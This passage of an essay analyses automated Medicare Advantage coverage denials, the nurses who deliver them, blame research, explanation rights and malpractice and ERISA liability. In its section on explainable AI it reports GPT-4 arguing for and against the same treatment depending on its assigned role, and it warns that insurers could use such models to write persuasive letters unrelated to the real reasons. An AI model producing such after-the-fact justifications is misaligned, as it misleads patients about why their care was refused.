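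She contrasts this with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been switched off. The safety driver may have been watching a television programme, so she was not blameless, but the public heard about her failure well before the software's.

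The nH Predict case has gone more like the Therac-25 case. Reporters and Senate staff studied internal documents before publishing, and their findings were about companies. This is good evidence that an investigation can direct blame to the right place, but much weaker evidence about whom a daughter will blame when she gets a notice at 4 p.m. on a Friday, before anyone has investigated.

People can also blame the insurer and still turn against the nurse. There is better evidence for that than for patients holding nurses responsible.

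### Disliking the bearer of bad news

John, Blunden and Liu (2019), in *Shooting the Messenger*, ran eleven experiments on how people feel about someone who brings bad news but did nothing to cause it. In one, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won $2, then handed it to a colleague to read out. Losers rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did. According to Leader's Edge (2020), a trade magazine, the losers acknowledged that the colleague had no control over the draw.

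In a hospital scenario described in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), participants imagined learning whether a skin biopsy showed cancer. One nurse gave the result and another was there to book a follow-up appointment. Bad news lowered participants' liking for the nurse who gave it, but not for the nurse who booked the appointment.

The effect was stronger when the news was unexpected or seemed unfair. In another scenario, an airline employee announced a three-hour delay, and participants liked the employee even less if another plane had taken their flight's slot. Participants who lost a 50-cent bet on the number of words in a newspaper headline also thought the researcher who told them had hoped they would lose.

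John and colleagues think people do this partly to make sense of events that seem random. If so, automated denials should provoke a strong reaction. The notice often comes as a surprise and gives no reasons, and it can seem absurd to the family of someone whom staff still lift out of bed with a hoist.

However, participants disliked the messenger less when they knew she meant well. A patient whose therapist has spent two weeks helping her walk has good evidence of that. She would probably feel more dislike for a doctor's receptionist or a stranger on the telephone who delivered the same denial.

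The stakes in these experiments were tiny or imaginary, and disliking someone is not the same as blaming her. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* cites several studies in which people did tend to blame messengers and suspect them of ill intent. But it mentions them only in passing, and it is about how doctors deliver serious diagnoses, not insurance decisions.

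A patient's dislike of the nurse who delivers a denial can hurt the patient as well as the nurse. John and colleagues warn that people may reject useful advice from a messenger they dislike, especially in medicine, where the messenger is often part of the solution. The nurse is often best placed to explain how to appeal, so a patient too angry to listen to her may miss the deadline.

### Mock jurors and doctors who disagree with AI

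The experiments most relevant to signers are about doctors who use AI to diagnose or treat patients. Real verdicts are scarce because most malpractice cases settle and the rest take years, so researchers ask members of the public to imagine they are jurors.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the patient sued. The researchers varied what participants heard about AI:

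| What participants heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share who sided against the radiologist fell by only about six percentage points. We would expect such a small drop if doctors absorb the blame for errors that software shares. But participants could judge only the radiologist, not the company that made the AI or the hospital that bought it, so the experiment can't show whether the radiologist was taking blame that belonged to either.

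Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a later experiment in which the same team tested whether the radiologist's routine matters. In it, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. The share was 53% if the radiologist looked at it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

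Reading a scan twice is more careful, so the jurors had a sensible reason to be more lenient. But hospitals can tell their radiologists which routine to follow. A hospital that saves money by having them read each scan once also exposes them to more blame when they miss something. An insurer that gives its medical directors a few seconds per case may be exposing them to more blame too.

The results also give doctors a reason to go along with AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients go through unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result.

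In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found that how people judge a doctor for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice depends on what the AI recommends. They analysed the answers of 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors, who had read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

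When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave the doctor an average rating of 5.45 for accepting its advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. The German doctors' ratings were higher, at 6.03 and 5.31, but the gap was almost the same. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference, with American averages of 5.16 and 5.03. The doctor therefore got the lowest ratings after departing from both the AI's advice and standard practice. Even then, the average was above the scale's midpoint, so many participants were prepared to defend the decision.

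The closest parallel in a nursing home case would be a medical director who ended coverage on day 16 when nH Predict had forecast 30 days. If the patient then fell at home, a jury would probably judge the director harshly. It might be more lenient with a director who had followed a forecast of 16 days, even if the patient was just as unfit to leave. But jurors may well be more suspicious of an insurer's software than of a hospital's, because the insurer saves money when it refuses care.

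### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tests the delivery of an automated denial or compares people's anger at a refusal by a human with their anger at a refusal by an algorithm. Either kind of refusal could provoke more anger. People might be less angry with software, which has no motives to resent, and blame the nurse, the only person present. Or they might be angrier because nobody seems to have looked at their case, and direct that anger at the company that set up the process.

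A fairly cheap experiment could test whether nurses who deliver denials become a moral crumple zone. Researchers could give all participants the same denial, but vary whether a doctor or a program made the decision and whether it came by post or from a nurse. Participants would then divide 100 points of blame among the nurse, the reviewing doctor, the insurer and the software company. If nurses work as a crumple zone, the insurer should get fewer points when a nurse delivers the denial than when it comes by post. If the insurer's share stays the same and participants merely like the nurse less, she is unpopular for bringing bad news but isn't absorbing the insurer's blame.

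### Sepsis Watch at Duke

The best evidence from a real hospital on what it is like to pass on a result one can't explain comes from Sepsis Watch, software designed to get patients treated sooner. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, this deep learning model estimates how likely each emergency patient is to develop sepsis in the next four hours. It updates hourly and shows each patient as a coloured card on a tablet, which nurses from the rapid response team monitor from elsewhere in the hospital. If a card is red for high risk, or black because the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, a nurse reads the patient's chart and telephones the emergency doctor.

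For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors a few months after the launch. Doctors sometimes asked why the system had flagged a patient who didn't look septic, and the nurses couldn't tell them, because the model gives no reasons for its scores. In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, a nurse who helped lead the team, says, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

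The nurses found ways to make the calls go better. They studied the chart beforehand so that they had clinical facts of their own to offer. They discussed several patients in one call, avoided ringing just before a shift change, and asked how the doctor was before getting to the point. The software had disrupted the hospital's usual relationships, for example by having nurses ring doctors to suggest a diagnosis, which they don't normally do. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the nurses' efforts to mend those relationships "repair work". They argue that this work is often hidden and undervalued, although the software would not have been much use without it.

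Staff also made up explanations. According to the WIRED article, one nurse believed the system searched medical records for keywords, which it doesn't. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Someone delivering a denial could easily make up an explanation too. A nurse who wants to give a family an answer might tell them Medicare only ever pays for twenty days, which sounds plausible but is wrong, and the family might not appeal.

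One nurse told Sandhu that when the programme began, some of the doctors asked whether it was a "lawsuit type of thing". They feared being sued for malpractice if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that their fear was reasonable, since participants were much harder on a radiologist who missed something that AI had caught.

Sepsis Watch seems to have worked fairly well for the nurses. Many were proud of their new role and thought the system was accurate. Four of the 15 people Sandhu interviewed had helped to develop the programme, which may have made the findings more favourable. But the hospital did respond to complaints. It changed the training and stopped requiring nurses to call about a patient once doctors had begun treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

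A nurse who delivers an insurer's denial has few of these advantages. At Duke, the nurse could check a score against the patient's chart, the doctor could disagree with the score, and the people who built the software worked for the same institution. In a nursing home, the nurse may have plenty of evidence in the chart that the patient needs to stay, but nobody she can call who can change the decision. Her employer didn't choose the insurer's software and can't fix it.

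CMS's estimates imply that delivering the notices also took about 3.5 million hours in 2023, worked by staff of care providers, not insurers. The ten minutes CMS allows for each notice may be enough to go through the form and get a signature. If the family is frightened or wants an explanation, the nurse has to take the extra time from other patients. If she handles the conversation well, the insurer may get fewer complaints about a decision she thought was wrong.

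## Who owes the patient an explanation, and of what?

When a family asks why coverage is ending, they may want to know which rule the insurer applied, what it believes about the patient's condition, how its software reached a forecast, or who made the decision and how to challenge it. Different people usually know the answers to these questions. An organisation can fully answer one of them without helping the patient challenge the decision.

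### One denial, explained four ways

Suppose an 84-year-old woman is in a nursing home after breaking her hip, and her Medicare Advantage plan stops paying for her stay on the seventeenth day. A complete explanation would have four parts.

| Part of the explanation | What it might be in her case | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Medicare pays only while she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient. | Anyone, since Medicare publishes its rules, though a plan may also use internal criteria |
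| The facts | According to the plan, she could walk 50 metres with a walker on day 15 and get out of bed alone. | The plan |
| How the software reached its result | It found 500 similar patients, whose stays averaged 16.6 days. | The tool builder, and perhaps the plan |
| Who decided, and how to appeal | A medical director at the plan approved the denial. She can telephone an independent reviewer by noon tomorrow. | The plan knows who decided, and the notice explains how to appeal |

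To win an appeal, the patient mainly needs to know which facts the plan relied on and which rule they supposedly fail to meet. Suppose her therapist wrote that she could walk 5 metres, and someone at the plan misread it as 50. If the plan tells her it relied on the longer distance, the therapist can quickly correct the mistake. If it doesn't, her daughter may spend the whole appeal describing her mother's pain and never mention how far she can walk.

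Knowing how the software works would help her much less, because the reviewer will consider whether she still needs daily therapy, not how long other patients stayed. Evidence about how staff used the software matters more in a lawsuit like the one against UnitedHealth, which is about who made the decision. A patient who only wants her coverage back often doesn't need that evidence.

But when the software's formula is the rule, a patient cannot check the decision without seeing the formula. In Arkansas, the formula alone set a person's hours of care from her answers. The same problem led to the constitutional ruling against Idaho in K.W. v. Armstrong.

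### What nursing home patients learn, and when

CMS's *Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage* gives a Medicare Advantage patient the date coverage ends and the steps for an appeal, but it doesn't make clear who decided. The standard wording is "Your provider and/or health plan determined that Medicare probably won't pay", so a patient could reasonably blame the nursing home.

The reasons come in the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which the plan sends only after she appeals. Federal regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, set a very fast timetable. If coverage ends on a Wednesday, it could run like this:

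1. On Monday, the nursing home delivers the notice.
2. By noon on Tuesday, the patient must ask an independent reviewer for a fast appeal, in writing or by telephone.
3. The reviewer tells the plan and the nursing home the same day. By close of business, the plan must send the patient the detailed explanation and give the reviewer its evidence.
4. The reviewer asks the patient what she thinks of the plan's reasons, and decides by close of business on the day after it gets the information it needs. That could be Wednesday.
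5. If she loses, she has 60 days to ask the reviewer to reconsider, and the reviewer then has up to 14 days to answer. After that she can go to an administrative law judge, and eventually to a federal court.

A patient who gets the notice at 4 p.m. on a Friday therefore has 20 hours to decide whether to appeal, without having seen the reasons. Once the reasons arrive, she may have one evening to read them and find a therapist who can answer them.

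In the detailed explanation, the plan must say specifically why it considers the care no longer necessary or no longer covered. It must describe the Medicare rule, any policy or rationale of its own behind the decision, and enough facts about the patient to show how the rule applies to her. A plan that followed these requirements would have told our patient about the 50 metres.

The requirements don't mention software. A plan whose real rationale was a forecast would arguably have to disclose the forecast, but a plan that maintains its doctor applied Medicare's criteria can leave it out. The patient can also ask for copies of whatever the plan sent the reviewer, and the plan must provide them by the end of the next day. She would get the nH Predict report this way only if the plan had chosen to send it to the reviewer.

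There is a reasonable case for holding back the detailed reasons. Many notices presumably come when everyone expected treatment to end, and writing an individual explanation for each would waste a lot of time. The plan also bears the burden of proof, so a patient can appeal with one telephone call and without making an argument. If the plan is slow to supply its records, it pays for the extra days of care.

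But the burden of proof helps only patients who appeal, and without the reasons they can't judge whether an appeal is worth the risk. A patient who stays on and loses may owe hundreds of dollars a day. The saving in time is also smaller than it looks, because if a medical director has reviewed the patient's records and found that she no longer qualifies, the reasons should already be in the file.

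According to the Federal Register, Medicare created these notices in 2003 after settling Grijalva v. Shalala, a class action over private plans. The Health Care Financing Administration's original proposal, *Medicare Program; Improvements to the Medicare+Choice Appeal and Grievance Procedures* (2001), would have given patients at least four days' notice, but the final rule gave them two.

### Employer plans and prior authorization

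The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' health plans and requires them to give their reasons with a denial. Under the Labor Department's regulation, the denial letter must state the specific reasons, cite the plan terms behind them, describe any missing information that would complete the claim, and explain how to appeal. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, it must include the guideline or offer a free copy. If it denied care as medically unnecessary, it must explain how its clinical judgment applies to the patient, or offer to do so free of charge.

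The patient then has at least 180 days to appeal and can ask for every document relevant to her claim. Under the regulation, a document is relevant if the plan considered or generated it while making the decision, even if the plan didn't rely on it. A forecast that software produced about her during the review would seem to qualify. So although she would be unlikely to get the model itself, a member of an employer plan probably has a better way to get a report like nH Predict's than a nursing home patient in Medicare Advantage does.

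In practice, a lot depends on how seriously the insurer takes the word "specific". Cigna called Nick van Terheyden's blood test "not medically necessary", a conclusion that gives the patient no fact to dispute.

Since 1 January 2026, a CMS rule has also required Medicare Advantage plans, among other insurers, to give the doctor or facility a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization for anything other than drugs. Medicare Advantage plans already had to give patients specific reasons in writing, but a doctor can often do more with a reason than a patient can. For example, if a plan refuses surgery because it never received a scan, the doctor can send it.

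The 2026 rule did not add reasons to the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. As a result, a plan that approves a woman's nursing home stay and stops paying 16 days later doesn't have to tell her why until she appeals, even though a plan that refuses to cover the stay in the first place must explain at once. It's hard to see a good reason for the difference, since a patient whose coverage is ending has much less time to respond.

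### European law and the score that someone else relies on

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people two relevant rights, though it is not specific to health care. Under Article 22, they have a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when a person consents, but that person can still ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

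The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole in Article 22. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Article 22 does not apply unless the employee is just rubber-stamping the recommendation. Under this test, Article 22 would probably still apply if a doctor signed 50 refusals in 10 seconds, but it would not apply if the doctor read each file.

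Splitting the work between two companies can also let them avoid explaining a decision, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely ruled this out in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

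The judges noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their reasoning that people would otherwise face a gap in legal protection. The bank that made the formal decision would usually not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything. Patients face a similar gap when the nursing home doesn't know the reasons for a denial and the software company calls its product a planning tool.

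If a European health insurer bought forecasts from a separate company and ended coverage on the predicted day in nearly every case, the forecasting company would probably be making automated decisions itself, even if the insurer's doctors signed every decision. It probably wouldn't be if the doctors often departed from the forecasts, so a court would need to know how often they did.

### What counts as meaningful information

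An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit inadequate. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how.

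Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because hardly anyone could understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how much different data would have changed the result. For example, the company could tell a nursing home patient that her forecast would have been 22 days instead of 16 if her record had shown that she lived alone. If she does live alone, she would then know that her record contains an error.

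Before this ruling, some courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required companies to disclose only the weight each factor carries across all cases (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). Such averages can mislead, because income might count for half of a credit model's results overall while one applicant's refusal depended almost entirely on her credit history.

The CJEU also ruled that a company that wants to keep a trade secret confidential must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule. This compromise is sensible, and it would have spared families in Idaho a long fight over whether anyone outside the state government could see the formula.

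### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that does not depend on the decision being fully automated, so a doctor's signature would not remove it. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

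The right applies only to the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The list includes software that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, including health care. For private health insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing. Software that helps a private insurer refuse individual claims is not obviously on the list.

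Simple formulas may also fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Article 86 might therefore not apply to a European version of the Arkansas formula, although the GDPR still could.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a patient who invoked it before that date would probably fail, though a court could read the two dates differently.

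Older software may stay exempt for longer. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, a company that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the new rules apply can keep supplying that type without additional obligations until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Before the amendments passed, critics quoted by Tech Policy Press warned that the delays could weaken the law. For patients, the exemption may matter more than the delays, because an insurer could keep using an old tool for years.

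### Does the messenger owe an explanation?

These laws put the duty to give reasons on organisations.

| Situation | Who owes the reasons | When the patient can get them | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage plan ends a nursing home stay | The plan | After she appeals | The rule and the facts |
| Medicare Advantage plan refuses prior authorization | The plan | With the refusal | Specific reasons, which the doctor also gets since 2026 |
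| Employer plan refuses a claim (ERISA) | The plan | With the refusal, and more on request | The rule, the clinical judgment and the relevant documents |
| Automated decision under the GDPR | The organisation that controls the use of her data | On request | Which data it used and how |
| High-risk AI under Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | On request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

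None of them requires a nurse to explain an insurer's decision just because she delivered it, but her employer may owe the explanation if it made the decision. In traditional Medicare, the nursing home decides that covered care should end, so it has to provide the detailed explanation when a patient appeals. A nurse could therefore deliver the same form to two patients when her employer owes an explanation to only one of them.

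A staff member who delivers a denial usually doesn't have the reasons for it. If she owed every patient an explanation, she might fill the gap with a guess, as one nurse at Duke did about Sepsis Watch. One could still argue for that duty because she is the only person the patient can question. Professional ethics partly determines what she should tell the patient, but she can't pass on reasons that nobody has given her.

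In the SCHUFA ruling, the court was unwilling to let the duty to explain fall on an organisation that lacked the information. By the same reasoning, an insurer that sends its decisions through a nursing home should have to send its reasons too.

### Would explainable AI solve the problem?

Engineers have developed many methods for explaining the output of complex models. Górski describes four kinds, and each could produce something for a patient whose predicted stay is 15 days:

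- Feature importance shows how much each piece of data contributed, such as her age or her living situation.
- A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the complex one for patients like her.
- A counterfactual shows what would have changed the result, such as having no carer at home.
- Recourse tells her what she could do to change it. This might suit a loan applicant who can cancel a credit card, but a patient can't do much about a broken hip.

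These methods can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. Suppose a model predicts a stay of 20 days for everyone except patients who are over 80 and have a carer at home, for whom it predicts 15. For one such patient, SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, could attribute 2.5 days of the reduction to her age and 2.5 to her carer. Her daughter, who is her carer, might conclude that the forecast would rise by 2.5 days if she could no longer look after her mother. It would rise by five, because the model predicts a shorter stay only when both conditions hold.

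A patient could understand completely how nH Predict reached its forecast and still not know why the plan thinks she no longer needs therapy, so the explanation might not help her appeal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale (2017) with the point that an accurate account of what produced a result is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything.

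Explainable AI is more useful for finding bad data. The Arkansas amputee whose assessment recorded no foot problems needed only a list of the answers that went into the formula. Explainable AI can also help researchers find faults that affect many patients, although in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from systematically wrong models.

Górski argues that people affected by a decision need a justification more than a technical explanation. We ask a judge for the facts she found, the law she applied, and an argument that connects them, not for an account of which neurons fired while she was deciding. If she consults an expert, she can't justify the ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Górski argues that a bank that uses a credit score should have to meet a similar standard.

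Górski writes about consumer credit, but his argument applies at least as well to health coverage, where there are usually written criteria to compare with a medical record. The detailed explanation that Medicare Advantage plans must provide is already close to what he wants. The main weakness of his proposal is that a persuasive justification can have had nothing to do with the decision.

### A model that argued both sides

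In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School and editor of the journal NEJM AI, describes a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. A researcher asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to assess the case as a children's hormone specialist, and it recommended treatment. When the researcher asked it to take the view of a health insurer's representative, it gave scientifically grounded reasons for refusing the treatment.

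This is a single case involving an old model. But a more capable model would presumably produce better arguments for both sides, so progress in AI is unlikely to solve the problem. An insurer could use such a model to write each patient a fluent, detailed letter, regardless of what determined the decision. The letter might be no more honest than "not medically necessary", even though it would better satisfy a patient's wish for an individual answer.

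A medical director can also decide to refuse a claim first and look for a reason afterwards, and may sincerely believe that reason. Insurers had a financial incentive to do this long before they had language models. Kohane points out that approving 3% less care across the whole system could redirect billions of dollars.

Patients can check the stated reasons for a denial even if they don't know whether those were the real reasons. Suppose a boy's plan covers growth hormone if his level on a standard test is below 10, and his was 8. However persuasive the insurer's letter is, his doctor only has to point to the test result. If the letter gives his level as 12, it is wrong, whether a person or software wrote it.

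The judge who awarded Dolores Millam full coverage did something similar. The judge took evidence about Millam's condition and didn't require anyone to work out how the algorithm had made its prediction, but the ruling came only after Millam had gone home.

Checking an insurer's reasons works better if the insurer can't keep changing them. In Harlick v. Blue Shield of California (2012), an ERISA case, a federal appeals court refused to let an insurer defend a denial on a ground it had not given the patient during her internal appeals. An insurer that has to stand by the reasons in its letter has more cause to make sure they are true.

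This kind of check is much weaker when the criteria are vague. If the boy's plan simply covers treatment that is "medically necessary", both of GPT-4's arguments could be consistent with his record. The patient would then need an independent doctor to judge which argument is better.

A patient's denial letter can't reveal unequal treatment. Suppose software sends patients who live with family for review twice as often as patients who live alone. Every denial might rest on a true statement about the patient's recovery, while others who had recovered just as well kept their coverage because nobody reviewed their files. To detect this, a regulator would need the software's design and the results for thousands of patients, including those whose coverage continued.

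## Who is legally liable when a denied patient is harmed?

A right to reasons does not compensate a patient for an injury. Suppose the 84-year-old with the broken hip can't afford to stay once her plan stops paying, so her doctor discharges her on the seventeenth day. That night she falls and breaks her other hip. She might consider suing the doctor, the nursing home, the medical director who signed the denial, the insurer, or the company that made the software.

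To win a negligence claim in the US, a patient harmed by a denial generally has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused her injury. Such a claim would be weak against the nurse who handed her the notice, because the nurse had no say over coverage. The nurse could still be liable for her own mistakes, such as wrongly telling the patient that she had no right to appeal.

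The doctor is much easier to sue than the insurer, because he owed the patient a duty of care and signed the discharge. His obvious defence is that the insurer left him no real choice. The best-known ruling on that defence comes from a California case in which no doctor was a defendant.

### Wickline v. State of California

In January 1977 Lois Wickline had three operations in a week for a blocked artery supplying her legs. Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, had approved ten days in hospital. Her surgeon, Gerald Polonsky, wanted eight more to watch for clots and infection. According to Judge Rowen's opinion in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), the request went to a Medi-Cal nurse who could approve it but not refuse or shorten it. NaviHealth's coordinators have much the same power today. The nurse thought eight days was too long and telephoned whichever Medi-Cal doctor was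 free, and he authorised four.

That doctor decided without seeing the request form, and apparently without consulting a specialist in blood vessels. He left the form's space for reasons blank and could not later remember why he had chosen four days.

Wickline's three doctors knew they could telephone Medi-Cal to ask for more time, but none did. Wickline went home under protest on 21 January. Her leg turned white, then grey, then blue, and nine days later she was readmitted with a clot and an infection. Polonsky had to amputate the leg. He testified that she would have kept it if she had stayed the full eight days, although another of her doctors saw no connection between the discharge and the loss of her leg.

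She sued the state and a jury found in her favour, but the appeal court reversed the verdict. Every medical witness had agreed that the discharge met the professional standards of the time, and the court held that discharging her was the doctors' decision. Medi-Cal had refused to pay for four of the days, but nobody had asked it to reconsider, so in the court's view it had not overridden anyone's medical judgment.

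Rowen also warned that a doctor who "complies without protest with the limitations imposed by a third party payor", against his own medical judgment, "cannot avoid his ultimate responsibility for his patient's care" or use the payer as a "liability scapegoat". Rowen wrote that payers can be liable too when a badly designed or badly run cost-control system harms a patient, for instance when the payer arbitrarily ignores a doctor's appeal.

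So Wickline got nothing for her leg. The doctors had met the standard of care, and the state had not made the decision.

### How Wilson v. Blue Cross narrowed it

Howard Wilson Jr. entered a Los Angeles hospital on 1 March 1983 with major depression, drug dependency and anorexia. His doctor planned three to four weeks of treatment. After ten days, Western Medical, a company that reviewed hospital stays for Blue Cross, decided it could not justify a longer stay. Nobody in the family could afford the hospital, so he left, and he died by suicide on 31 March.

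His family sued the insurers, Western Medical and its reviewing doctor, John Wasserman. The trial court threw the case out, relying on Wickline. In 1990 the same division of the appeal court that had decided Wickline revived the family's case. In *Wilson v. Blue Cross of So. California*, Turner (1990), writing for the court, described Rowen's warning as dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed to decide Wickline and that later courts need not follow. He also considered it too broad to state the law correctly in every case.

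Turner asked instead whether each party's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death, a test that more than one party can meet. The evidence suggested that Wilson left only because the money had run out, so a jury could find that Western Medical's refusal was a substantial factor even though his own doctor had discharged him. Western Medical argued that the doctor should have asked it to reconsider. Turner replied that no defendant had shown such a request would have worked. He applied the same reasoning to Wasserman, the signer.

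The court decided only that Wilson's case should go to trial, not that anyone was liable. The refusal was also unusually hard to defend, because his policy covered up to 30 days of psychiatric care and left it to the attending doctor to decide whether he needed to be in hospital. The ruling did not clear treating doctors, so if our patient's doctor thought she was unsafe to go home and discharged her anyway, a court applying Wilson could hold both him and the insurer liable.

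### How much protest is enough?

Neither court set out what a doctor has to do. Rowen wrote that Polonsky should have made "some effort" to keep Wickline in hospital if he thought she needed to be there, and Medi-Cal's chief consultant in Los Angeles testified that he would have expected another request. A lawyer would probably check the patient's chart for evidence that the doctor had asked for more time and explained why.

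A doctor can do that without knowing the insurer's reasons. Polonsky was given none, but he could have telephoned to explain why the circulation in Wickline's leg mattered more than her temperature or her diet. Our patient's doctor could write to the independent reviewer that she cannot stand without help and lives alone, and ask the plan which facts it relied on. He cannot reasonably be expected to rebut a forecast he has never seen. The standard in negligence law is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done with the information available, which is lower than any ethical duty to appeal.

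If a protest against the denial fails, the doctor still has to decide whether discharge is safe, and he shouldn't record that the patient is fit to go home if he believes she isn't. The nursing home also has to take reasonable care over how she leaves. If it sends her to an empty flat with no walker and no home help, it may be liable if she falls, even if someone else decided to stop paying for her stay.

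### Employer plans and Aetna v. Davila

Even after *Wilson*, federal law usually prevents patients with insurance from a private employer from suing their insurers. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), which combined the claims of two Texas patients.

Aetna refused to pay for the arthritis drug that Juan Davila's doctor had prescribed. Davila took a different drug and allegedly had a severe reaction that required hospital treatment. Ruby Calad had major surgery, and a Cigna discharge nurse decided she did not qualify for more than a day in hospital. Calad alleged that she developed complications as a result and had to return to hospital. Both sued under a Texas law that required insurers to take ordinary care when making treatment decisions.

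The justices held unanimously that ERISA displaced, or "pre-empted", both claims. ERISA lets a member sue for the benefits her plan owes her, and the Court concluded that Congress meant this remedy to be exclusive. A state claim therefore fails if the patient could have sued for the benefits under ERISA and the insurer broke no legal duty independent of ERISA and the plan. The Texas duty was not independent enough, because an insurer could breach it only by refusing something the plan covered.

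Suppose an insurer won't cover another day in hospital, which costs $3,000, and leaving early would cause complications that cost the patient $60,000 in lost earnings. If she pays for the day herself, she can sue the insurer for the $3,000. If she can't afford it and goes home, she has no bill to claim for, and she can't recover the $60,000 from the insurer. The Supreme Court said that patients can pay first and seek reimbursement, or ask a judge for an emergency order. Neither is much help to someone with no savings who has to leave the next day. Crowell & Moring's *ERISA Preempts State Law Claims Challenging Coverage Denials* (2004), a law firm's briefing, quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg calling the result a "regulatory vacuum".

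ERISA doesn't protect the treating doctor in the same way. The Court noted that neither insurer was the patient's treating doctor or that doctor's employer, and a patient can still bring an ordinary malpractice claim against her doctor. If her doctor and someone acting for the insurer both contribute to an early discharge, she can therefore seek damages for her injury only from the doctor, even if the doctor wanted her to stay.

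Injured workers in California face a similar barrier. A reviewer stopped a man's supply of Klonopin, which he took for anxiety and depression after a back injury, and he alleged that nobody had warned him about the effects of stopping suddenly. The state's supreme court held that workers' compensation was his only remedy, according to Justia's summary of *King v. CompPartners, Inc.*

### Medicare Advantage and the Lokken ruling

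Our patient has a Medicare Advantage plan, so the Medicare Act is an obstacle to her legal claims. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided which of the families' claims over nH Predict could proceed despite the Act, in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

UnitedHealth argued that the families had to finish Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing, and none of them had. Judge Tunheim agreed that the rule applied but waived it. At that stage he had to treat the families' allegations as true. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process, so hardly anyone could get the final decision needed to sue. Meanwhile, patients who went without care could suffer injuries that no later payment would repair.

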